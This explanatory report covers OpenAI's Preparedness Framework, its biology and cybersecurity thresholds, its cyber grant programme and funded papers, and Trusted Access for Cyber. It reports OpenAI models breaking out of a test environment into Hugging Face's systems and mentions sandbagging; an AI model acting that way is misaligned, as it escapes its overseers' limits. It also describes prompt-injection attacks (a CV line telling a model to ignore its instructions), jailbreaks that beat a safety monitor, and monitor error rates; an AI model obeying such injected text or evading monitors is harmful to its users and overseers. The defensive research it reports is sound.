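# OpenAI's outside partnerships and grants on biological and cyber risk

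## Which risks does OpenAI track, and what follows when a model reaches a threshold?

Since 2023 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has offered money, free use of its models and special access to them to outsiders who work on the risks that advanced AI could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Its partners have ranged from security researchers to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US government laboratory where scientists built the first atomic bomb. OpenAI also lists both risks in its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities and what protection a model needs once it has them.

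### From four categories to three

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework, dated December 18, 2023, a "living document" for tracking, forecasting and guarding against catastrophic risks. It covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion, or a model's power to change what people believe and do; and model autonomy, or its ability to act, copy itself or improve itself without human help. In each category, OpenAI graded a model low, medium, high or critical, both without and with safeguards. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse or theft of a model, such as training it to refuse, monitoring its users, closing accounts and securing the model's files. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower.

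The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI dropped the low and medium grades, which had played no part in its work. It also stopped re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now called "flawed", and chose to assess each safeguard separately. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

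Three tracked categories remained: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these at every major release and ties protections to thresholds. It also lists research categories, which are risks it wants to study but for which it sets no binding thresholds: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (a model underperforming on tests), autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. For these, it promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop better measurements alone or with outside experts, and share summaries where feasible.

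Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need answers from society as a whole. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved the subject to the company's other rules, including limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and to its investigations of influence operations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. He pointed out that the 2023 version had a Critical level for persuasion, which covered content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. A model that could produce such content could surely do harm on the scale OpenAI has in mind. OpenAI's reply deals with ordinary influence operations but not that extreme case.

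### What gets a risk onto the list

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it drew in part from a similar policy at Meta:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from frontier AI to the severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the level of severe harm.
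- Net new: nobody could already bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors, using existing tools (OpenAI gives those of 2021 as its example) and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI's criterion that a tracked risk be measurable has little to do with how severe the risk is. In 2025, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear risk from its tracked risks to its research list, even though a nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people. OpenAI explained that the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. A company without that access would struggle to tell whether a model's answers were right. Biological risk is easier to measure because OpenAI's experts can write questions on five stages of making a biological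 weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong.

Measurability was probably not the only reason, since OpenAI also mentioned physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material and specialised equipment, which have more to do with whether a chatbot's help would matter. Still, the measurability criterion favours risks that a private company can design tests for.

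### High and Critical

Each tracked category has two thresholds. At High, a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. At Critical, it opens a route with no ready precedent. For biology and cybersecurity, the definitions and duties in the 2025 version come to this:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help, beyond what unlimited use of 2021's tools would give them, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Meet its High standard for security; meet its High standard for safeguards against misuse before outside release |
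| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, once connected to tools and equipment, complete the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat with no human stepping in | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard; contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness |
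| Cybersecurity, High | Remove the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations, including by automating them from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that are of use in real operations | Meet its High standards for security and, for outside release, for safeguards against misuse; guard against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use; contribute to policies and tools for cyberdefense |
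| Cybersecurity, Critical | With tools, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems with no human stepping in; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |

A novice here is someone with a basic technical background in the field. OpenAI's standard for a "highly dangerous" new threat is a new agent comparable to those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A hardened target is a system that its owners have deliberately secured.

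The High threshold in biology concerns uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. OpenAI fixed the comparison at 2021, before ChatGPT. This makes the threshold stricter than it may look, because a new model can cross it without being any more helpful than a rival's chatbot. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it judges that the overall risk is not meaningfully higher, announces the change and stays more protective than the other developer.

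Uplift in biology is also hard to measure, because no one can responsibly ask novices to make a pathogen and count how many succeed. Researchers instead use harmless proxy tasks that need similar skills, though how well these tasks represent making a pathogen is a separate question.

OpenAI's duties differ between cybersecurity and biology. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must add protections against the model itself, because a model that can hack might get around the sandboxes and monitors around it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that no other category triggers this duty. He was "moderately worried" about where OpenAI had set the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. OpenAI must also help the wider world with cyber defense once a model reaches High, while the matching duty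 in biology, on public policy and pandemic preparedness, starts only at Critical.

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would meet the Critical standard. It said only that it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### Who decides

Before a release covered by the framework, OpenAI runs automated tests with cut-off scores set in advance. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. It treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to get more out of the same model. OpenAI sends the results in a Capabilities Report to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company.

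The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", a slower inquiry that may include expert red teaming, independent evaluators or wet-lab experiments. For a model over a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how harm could occur, the protection against each type of harm, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk.

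The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision. The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can act without the group, which OpenAI states cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision.

Outsiders can supply evidence by testing a model's capabilities, testing its safeguards or giving the group an expert opinion. OpenAI decides in each case whether to ask them, and it promises independent evaluation only "when available and feasible".

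The group judges the evidence as a whole, not test scores alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from 2026, explains that some tests can help rule out a threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that a model has reached it. When OpenAI could not rule out a threshold, it sometimes treated the model as having reached it as a precaution, as it did with ChatGPT agent in 2025. A High classification is therefore not by itself a finding that a model is dangerous.

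Stein-Perlman thought the new structure more sensible than the old one, but judged that it commits OpenAI to little on safeguards because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that they work. OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. There is also some doubt about staffing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

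### A rewrite under way, and a second framework for the law

The April 2025 version still seems to be the current one in early December 2026, though OpenAI has announced a successor. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. It did so because its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because a coming model, Astra, looked as if it might be Critical in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI thinks the existing framework no longer fits the systems it is building. The 2025 version does cover some internal use, but most of its procedure concerns the moment of release, and the break-in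 happened during internal testing.

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it seems not to have done so before Astra. *Path to Astra*, the post in which OpenAI rated the model Critical on September 1, still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It added safeguards for Astra and judged them sufficient, but did not first publish a general Critical standard in the framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported work on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about the risks of a training run. That work may or may not become part of the next version of the April 2025 framework.

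OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", the company wrote, and covers practices that go beyond the law. The two frameworks are nearly the same for biology and cybersecurity. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers, and the upper two largely repeat the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds.

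The legal document sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It covers cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. New laws have thus returned nuclear risk and something close to persuasion to the list, at least by name, but OpenAI is no better able to measure them and has not given either a worked-out threshold. OpenAI repeats that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to deal with that risk by monitoring after release.

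### Three reasons to go outside

A company with thresholds like these needs some things it cannot easily produce alone, most obviously measurement. Automated questions test what a model knows, but only trials with people in a lab can show whether a novice does better lab work with a model's help. Those trials require laboratories, biosafety staff and volunteers, and measuring anything classified requires a government.

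OpenAI also has to find out whether its safeguards work, and the people who built them are poorly placed to judge. The usual method is red teaming, in which experts try to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI lists outside stress tests and public rewards for successful attacks among the evidence it might use. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

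Most of the capabilities in question are dual use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them, and a model that can troubleshoot an experiment is as useful to a vaccine developer as to a terrorist. If OpenAI blocks such help for everyone, the people defending against misuse lose it too. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last, and concludes that defenders should have advanced models soon. The argument holds only if defenders fix weaknesses faster than attackers find them, and if attackers do not get the models through the same access.

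Trusted access is OpenAI's answer to that last worry. Vetted users get a more capable or less restricted model than the public does. The 2025 framework counts this as a safeguard, alongside refusals and monitoring. OpenAI may argue that a release is safe because it has verified users' identities, tailored the usage rules and limited what each group can do. Trusted access can also supply OpenAI's partners with models for their work. It often comes with API credits, which are prepaid use of the models in place of cash.

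Some projects serve more than one of these needs. In December 2025 OpenAI described a Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced outside defenders advise on the line between useful capability and misuse. OpenAI wanted their advice for both its evaluations and its safeguards.

The main programmes, with the need that each chiefly served and the state of the framework at the time, were these:

| Date | Programme | Main need | State of the framework |
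|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Cybersecurity Grant Program opens | Stronger defenders | None yet; the first version came six months later |
| July 2024 | OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announce a laboratory study in biology | Measurement | First version |
| Mid-2025 | Biodefense summit | Stronger defenders | Second version; models nearing High in biology |
| December 2025 | Frontier Risk Council, starting with cybersecurity | Measurement and safeguards | Second version; no model yet treated as High in cybersecurity |
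| From February 2026 | Credits and restricted-model access for cyber defenders | Stronger defenders | Second version; first model treated as High in cybersecurity |

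## What did the Cybersecurity Grant Program fund from 2023 to 2025?

The Cybersecurity Grant Program is the oldest of these programmes. In June 2023 OpenAI set aside $1 million for it and invited proposals from defenders anywhere in the world. The program aimed to get advanced AI to defenders first, develop ways of measuring models' cybersecurity capabilities, and improve discussion between the AI and cybersecurity fields. OpenAI offered grants in increments of $10,000, as API credits, cash or something equivalent, and preferred practical tools and methods to theory. It would not consider offensive projects "at this time". It asked that work be intended for wide public sharing and gave priority to applicants with a clear plan for this.

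OpenAI listed 16 project ideas, such as sorting security alerts automatically, patching flaws, setting traps for intruders and helping developers move code to safer programming languages. Nearly all used AI to defend ordinary computer systems. Only one, confidential computing on the chips that run AI models, was about protecting AI itself. None was about measuring a model's capabilities, though that was one of the program's three aims.

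### The terms

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) bound everyone who submitted a proposal. Grantees could spend an award only on the approved project, and they could not sell credits, transfer them or exchange them for cash. They had to disclose related research and any other funding. OpenAI could use grantees' names and project descriptions in its promotional material. Grantees needed OpenAI's permission to use its name for anything other than mentioning the award. OpenAI could end the arrangement if it decided that someone's participation exposed anyone to liability or harm.

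Grantees kept the intellectual property in their proposals. The terms do not mention ownership of the results, and they give OpenAI no right to review or block a paper. The lack of such a right matters for judging the programme because some grantees later published results showing that OpenAI's models performed poorly.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, a form from a later round, lets applicants choose between a full research grant and credits alone. OpenAI advises them to keep projects small and asks for data on where current models fall short in security work. Applicants must also accept that OpenAI may develop or fund a similar or identical project without them. Funders that do their own research often want such a clause because they can't prove they had an idea first, but it leaves a rejected applicant little recourse if OpenAI later builds something close to the proposal.

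### How many projects, and how much money?

OpenAI had received over 600 applications by June 2024, according to its *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024). In March 2025, *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) put the total at over a thousand applications and 28 funded projects, an acceptance rate of under 3 percent. The later application form mentions "thousands of applications in previous rounds", so either many more people applied afterwards or OpenAI was counting differently.

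OpenAI has not disclosed the size of any award, the split between cash and credits, or whether it spent all of the original $1 million. If each of the 28 projects received at least one $10,000 increment, the total was at least $280,000. If OpenAI did not add to the original fund, the average award was at most about $36,000. OpenAI named eight projects in 2024, but its 2025 update gave only the total number, so about 20 have not been publicly named.

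Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder, recommended two grants for the kind of measurement that OpenAI had named as an aim, each larger than OpenAI's entire original fund. It recommended $2,937,000 for a Stanford University project to build a test of language models' cybersecurity capabilities, and $1,721,079 for a similar project at the University of Maryland.

### The eight named projects

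Three of the projects protect AI models or the data people give them. The other five use AI to defend something else, or teach people to use AI.

| Grantee | Project | What it defends |
|---|---|---|
| David Wagner's laboratory, UC Berkeley | Defences against prompt injection | AI models |
| Adam Breuer's laboratory, Dartmouth College | Stopping attackers from reconstructing private training data | AI models |
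| Mithril Security | Running models on chips in sealed "enclaves", so that even administrators cannot see users' data | AI models and their users |
| Coguard | Finding software that someone has configured unsafely | Other systems |
| Boston University | Detecting and fixing flaws in code | Other systems |
| Alvaro Cardenas's group, UC Santa Cruz | AI agents that respond to network intruders | Other systems |
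| MIT Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Automated red teaming of networks; agents in hacking contests | Other systems |
| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro | Training and free tools for journalists, students and investigators, including investigators of atrocity crimes | People who use AI in investigations |

Work on protecting AI models makes up a larger share of this list than of the launch ideas. OpenAI has an interest in that work because attacks that hijack chatbots or extract their training data could also be used against ChatGPT. OpenAI chose which eight of the 28 projects to highlight, so the list may not reflect the overall mix.

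The MIT project is hard to reconcile with the ban on offensive work. OpenAI described it as a loop in which a model plans an action against a network, carries it out and reports on the result. The MIT group had already published a paper on this, *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (2023), whose title refers to amateurs who attack systems with other people's tools. Software that tests a network this way can also be used to attack one, so the ban seems to have applied to a project's purpose and not its techniques.

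Not all of the named projects were meant to produce academic papers. Mithril, for example, published code and a technical description of its design. The university groups' papers give more detail on what the research found and, in some cases, on who paid for it.

### Berkeley: separating instructions from data

Prompt injection is an attack on software that feeds outside text to a language model. Suppose an employer uses a model to score job applicants, and one applicant hides a line in tiny print at the end of a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and give full marks. The model receives the employer's instructions and the CV as one stream of text, so it may follow the applicant's line.

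Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, compared this to an old trick on the telephone network. Early payphones sent control signals over the same channel as the caller's voice, so a toy whistle of the right pitch could get free calls. Engineers fixed the problem by separating the two channels. StruQ, from Wagner's laboratory, tries to do the same for language models:

1. A program in front of the model takes the instruction and the data as separate inputs. It marks where each begins with reserved symbols that the model treats as different from any ordinary text.
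2. The program deletes anything in the data that imitates those symbols, and repeats this until nothing is left to delete.
3. The researchers train the model on a mixture of examples. About half are normal. The rest have a stray instruction in the data, in some cases after a fake answer meant to convince the model that its first task is over. The correct response always ignores the stray instruction.

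The researchers started with two open models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, Llama-7B from Meta and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral. They chose these because ordinary instruction training teaches a model to obey an instruction wherever it appears. They then attacked each model on 208 tasks, mostly by trying to make it print the word "hacked". The table gives the share of attacks that worked, without and with the defence.

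| Attack | Llama, before and after | Mistral, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore its instructions | 12% → 0% | 11% → 0% |
| Fake answer followed by a new instruction | 96% → 0% | 96% → 0% |
| Winning entries from a public hacking contest | 52% → 0% | 38% → 0% |
| Another language model writes and refines the attack | 97% → 9% | 100% → 36% |
| Computer search using the model's internal gradients | 97% → 58% | 99% → 56% |

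Simpler defences did much worse. When the researchers added a warning to the prompt on Llama, the fake-answer attack still worked 83 percent of the time, and when they repeated the original task after the data, it worked 39 percent of the time. StruQ also barely lowered the quality of the models' ordinary answers.

StruQ is weakest against the attacks in the last two rows. Both tailor the injected text to each task, while StruQ's training used generic injections. The gradient search needs access to the model's internals and about 256,000 queries per attack, so few real attackers could run it against a closed model, though anyone can run it against an open one. Chen and colleagues present the gradient search as a worst case and call StruQ a first step. StruQ also suits programs better than chatbots, because people chatting with a model are unlikely to label which parts of their messages are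 instructions.

Their acknowledgements list OpenAI among nine sources of support, including the US National Science Foundation, Google and IBM, but do not name the grant programme. This project also has the clearest link to an OpenAI product. Several months after the first version of *StruQ*, Wallace and colleagues introduced the "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions by where they come from, and OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues write that the hierarchy can be seen as a generalisation of their method. They do not claim that OpenAI took the idea from them, and OpenAI was already using special symbols to mark where a chat message begins. The grant may have sped up the work or brought the two groups into contact, but the papers do not show whether it did either.

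### Dartmouth: hiding the training data

Breuer's laboratory worked on a different leak, the model inversion attack. The attacker queries a model repeatedly and uses the answers to reconstruct examples from its training data, which could include private images. Defences usually make the model less accurate or slower to train.

*Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures* (2024) tested a network design with sparse coding layers, which represent each input with only a few active features. The researchers reasoned that these layers would discard private detail the model does not need for its task. In their tests, the network was about as accurate as networks with the best existing defences, or more accurate, and attackers' reconstructions were worse by factors of 1.1 to 18.3, depending on the measure of quality. The low end of that range is barely an improvement,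 so how much the defence helps depends heavily on how reconstruction quality is measured. The team released its code. Some of its members were at Los Alamos, but this work was unrelated to OpenAI's biology study there.

### Boston University: can a model find a flaw?

In 2023 many people proposed using language models to help find security flaws in code. Ullah, Han and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023). They wrote 48 short programs, half with a flaw and half with the same flaw repaired. They added 150 altered versions, with changes such as new function names or extra spaces, and 30 samples from real open-source projects. The flaws in the real samples all became public in 2023, after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised them.

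The researchers asked each model whether a piece of code had a particular kind of flaw, using 17 styles of prompt. They used GPT-4 to extract each yes-or-no answer and the reason for it, and compared the reason with a human expert's explanation. Checking the reason matters because a model that guesses will be right half the time on this set.

GPT-4 did best and judged 43 of the 48 handmade programs correctly with its best prompts. But small changes to the code, such as renaming a function or adding a harmless call to a function known for security problems, led it to a wrong answer in 17 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for PaLM 2. On the real projects, every model made mistakes, and the models often called repaired code vulnerable, so a developer who relied on them would have spent much of their time on false alarms.

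The paper credits the software company Red Hat and the National Science Foundation but not OpenAI, although OpenAI's 2024 update names three of the paper's authors as grantees. The team tested the models in October 2023, only four months after the programme opened, so this work may well have won the grant rather than been funded by it. OpenAI described the funded project as improving models' ability to find and fix flaws, which would be a natural next step.

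*QuiLL* (2025) objected that evaluations like this test rely on known flaws and handmade context, whereas a real user does not know what the flaw is or whether there is one. Two of the Boston researchers went on to a harder task. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) built a system called CVE-Genie that starts from the public record of a known flaw. One group of AI agents collects the details, a second rebuilds the vulnerable software, a third writes an attack that works on it, and a fourth writes a check that the attack worked. In most stages, one agent does the work and another criticises it.

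CVE-Genie, using two newer OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, reproduced 428 of 841 recent flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. Dividing the work among agents was essential. A single agent with the same tools reproduced none of 15 flaws that the full system could reproduce reliably. Without its feedback loops, CVE-Genie reproduced only 5 of the 15.

These results do not directly contradict the 2023 paper, since reproducing a flaw from its description is easier in one important way than finding an unknown one. But the "yet" in the paper's title was justified, as OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. The 2023 scores are now useful mainly as a baseline and as a warning that models can score well on tidy examples but perform poorly on real code.

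CVE-Genie is dual use as well: it gives researchers realistic data for testing their tools by writing working attacks.

### Santa Cruz: a team of AI defenders

The Santa Cruz group asked whether language models can defend a network on their own. Most earlier systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. These programs are fast, but they need long training in a simulator, their decisions are hard to explain, and they often fail on unfamiliar networks. Language models already have general knowledge of security and can explain their decisions in plain English.

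*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in CAGE 4, a simulated network from an international research competition. Five agents each defend part of the network while an attacker tries to spread through it and simulated employees try to work. The defenders lose points whenever the employees cannot use a service, whether the attacker or a defender's mistake caused the outage.

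The simulator gives its agents strings of numbers, so the researchers wrote software that turns them into a short report of what the agent last did, whether it worked and what looks suspicious. The language model picks an action, such as analysing a machine or planting a decoy, and gives its reason. The agents can also send each other one byte per turn. The researchers used its eight bits to signal which parts of the network seemed to be the source of attacks, how badly the sender's own part was compromised and whether the sender was busy.

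A team of defenders that used GPT-4o mini did much worse than a team trained by reinforcement learning. Its average score across the different attackers was −2,547, compared with −493 for the trained team, where closer to zero is better. Against one type of attacker, it scored worse than no defence at all. A run took it about 78 minutes, compared with 45 seconds for the trained team. The language models sometimes misread their teammates' messages or changed the meaning of an action.

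Some of this gap comes from the set-up. The trained agents had practised in the simulator with its scoring rule. The researchers did not tell the language models about the rule, or even that they were in a simulation, because they wanted to see how the models would reason about a real network. The scoring also counts only lost service, so an intruder who quietly takes control of a machine has little effect on the score. Each test was only two games of 500 turns. Even so, the results fall well short of the paper's title. The paper has stronger evidence about reasoning. The best model tested, o3-mini, gave explanations that mostly made sense as security practice, and it could work in a team with trained agents.

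Of these papers, the one by Castro and colleagues has the fullest acknowledgement of OpenAI's support. They thank its "Cybergrant program" for API credits and funding, and also thank the US Air Force and a national centre for transport cybersecurity. API credits suit this work because it requires many calls to a model. In one test against one attacker, five agents each choose an action on 1,000 turns, which takes about 5,000 calls, and the group tested several attackers and models.

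Other researchers have continued this line of research. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Santa Cruz paper and was funded by the US Military Academy and DARPA, the American defence research agency.

### Did the money buy research or goodwill?

A sceptic could say that grants of this size mostly buy good publicity. The average grant of $36,000 would probably not cover a doctoral student at an American university for a year, including tuition and overheads. Credits cost OpenAI less than their face value and get researchers used to its products. The launch drew immediate coverage, including Naraine's *OpenAI Unveils Million-Dollar Cybersecurity Grant Program*, which put the sum in its headline and repeated the company's terms. OpenAI could then say it had sponsored the work of well-known laboratories, even where other funders had paid for most of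 it.

The acknowledgements partly support this. *StruQ* lists OpenAI as one of nine supporters, and the 2023 Boston paper does not mention OpenAI. The transport centre that helped pay for the Santa Cruz study had a five-year, $20 million federal grant to share among nine universities, according to UC Santa Cruz (2023). That averages about $2.2 million per university, roughly 60 times the likely average award from OpenAI. Most of this research would probably have happened in some form without the programme.

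The papers' findings suggest that OpenAI wanted more than goodwill. A company seeking only goodwill would be unlikely to support people who show that its best model fails on real code, or that its models defend a network worse than an older and cheaper method. OpenAI named the Boston team as grantees six months after their unflattering paper came out. The Santa Cruz group reported a poor result for GPT-4o mini and thanked OpenAI in the same paper. Their work is also the best case for small grants, because they needed thousands of model calls, which the credits paid for.

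So the goodwill explanation fits the size of the awards and the way OpenAI advertised them, but not the choice of grantees. The programme seems to have funded modest additions to research already under way, and was probably most useful where the main cost was access to models. It is hard to know whether it funded much beyond that, because 20 of the 28 projects have not been publicly named. The programme did worst on its measurement aim. The Boston and Santa Cruz papers measure what models can do, but neither is a general test of cyber capability of the sort Open Philanthropy paid millions for.

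### New priorities in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI widened the programme and set five priorities: finding and patching software flaws, protecting private training data, detecting and responding to skilled and persistent intruders, connecting AI reliably to existing security tools, and making AI agents more resistant to attack. Several of these continue the earlier projects. Breuer's subject is the privacy of training data, and the priority on agents includes prompt injection. Prompt injection had become more serious because OpenAI was now selling Operator, an agent that acts on websites for its users, and instructions planted in a web page can do more damage through such an agent than a hidden line in a CV can.

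OpenAI also introduced microgrants for quick prototypes. These consist only of API credits, so they cannot cover salaries or equipment. In the same announcement, OpenAI raised its top reward for reporting a serious flaw in its own systems from $20,000 to $100,000, nearly three times the likely average research grant.

In 2026, OpenAI committed far more in credits to defenders and tied these commitments to a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) says that access under this scheme "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

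## How did cyber grants become subsidised access to restricted models?

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks. Through its Cybersecurity Grant Program, it also committed $10 million in API credits, ten times the original fund, to people who defend computer systems. The same day, it began Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets defenders who verify their identity do work that OpenAI's safeguards might otherwise block. This access became more important than the credits over the following months, as OpenAI's models got better at hacking and the company restricted what the public could do with them. Defenders increasingly needed OpenAI's permission as well as its credits.

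### A High rating as a precaution

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, as it explained in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), but it could not rule this out. No earlier model had passed all three of its warning tests:

- Capture the flag: puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden string. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
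- CVE-Bench: real flaws in web applications, which the model must find and exploit without seeing the source code. The new model succeeded 90 percent of the time and the old one 87 percent.
- Cyber Range: attacks on a simulated network from start to finish. The new model passed 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one 8.

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is the test that measures consistency. OpenAI ran its 34 challenges three times each, so the gap between scores of 87 and 90 percent is about three of the 102 attempts. The Cyber Range result is better evidence of progress, although a model needed only one success in 16 tries to pass a scenario, and the simulated networks were tidier and less well defended than a real hardened target.

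Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, tried a near-final version of the model on its own challenges. The model succeeded in 86 percent of runs on simulated network attacks and 53 percent on evading detection, but it completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in a harder test called CyScenarioBench. In its *Model Evaluation*, Irregular described the High rating as "a conservative deployment posture", which seems right. The rating still brought new restrictions for every user, which gave defenders a reason to want an exemption.

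### Why OpenAI checks the person as well as the request

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to show why it is hard to tell defenders from attackers. The request could come from a developer who plans to repair a program or from an attacker who has copied someone else's. The code and the model's work would be the same in either case, and the only evidence of ownership would be the word "my". Even a request for a working attack is not conclusive, since defenders often write attacks to prove that a flaw is real.

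OpenAI sorts cybersecurity requests into three groups. It counts educational and ordinary security work as low-risk dual use. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and automated searches for flaws. Harmful actions include stealing credentials, running malware or damaging someone else's system. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk requests, give limited answers to high-risk ones and refuse harmful actions.

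Two monitors also check the conversation. A fast one picks out anything related to cybersecurity and passes it to a slower one, which uses reasoning to determine the content's group. OpenAI can then warn the user, restrict or ban the account, or send the work to a weaker model, which at launch was GPT-5.2, according to its developer page *Cyber Safety*.

The slower monitor makes many mistakes on hard cases. OpenAI tested it on borderline requests and on attacks that had fooled an earlier version. It caught 89 percent of the model responses it should have, but only 24 percent of the responses it flagged belonged in the high-risk or harmful groups. These figures probably don't apply to ordinary traffic, which contains fewer hard cases, but security researchers deal with hard cases in much of their daily work.

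Trusted Access is meant to spare legitimate users some of this. At first, any logged-in user could use the model's high-risk capabilities under monitoring, but anyone who used them often had to verify their identity to keep access. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explained in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that individuals verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona checks. Teams that needed still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

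Verified users may test systems they have permission to attack, take malware apart and investigate ways around detection. OpenAI still forbids them to steal data, create or deploy malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests. It keeps monitoring them and can withdraw their access.

An identity check gives OpenAI a person to hold responsible and makes it harder for a banned user to come back, but it cannot show what someone intends. OpenAI acknowledged that malicious people might pass its vetting, that the verification company might make mistakes, and that someone could split an attack into pieces that each look harmless.

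Attackers may also get the help they want without applying for trusted access. OpenAI paid for red teaming of the slower monitor, and in 1,375 hours the testers found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a safeguard on a whole range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed one in only about 10 hours. Its single message worked on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests when the testers could try each up to 200 times. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that it can still catch and ban the people who use them. But weaker safeguards on the public model make trusted access less effective at keeping dangerous help from attackers.

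### GPT-5.4-Cyber and the higher tiers

In April OpenAI began to train separate models for vetted defenders. The first was GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work than the ordinary GPT-5.4 and can analyse compiled software without its source code. This is useful for studying malware, because its source code is rarely available. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it would expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers for people willing to prove that they work as defenders, and gave only the highest tiers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

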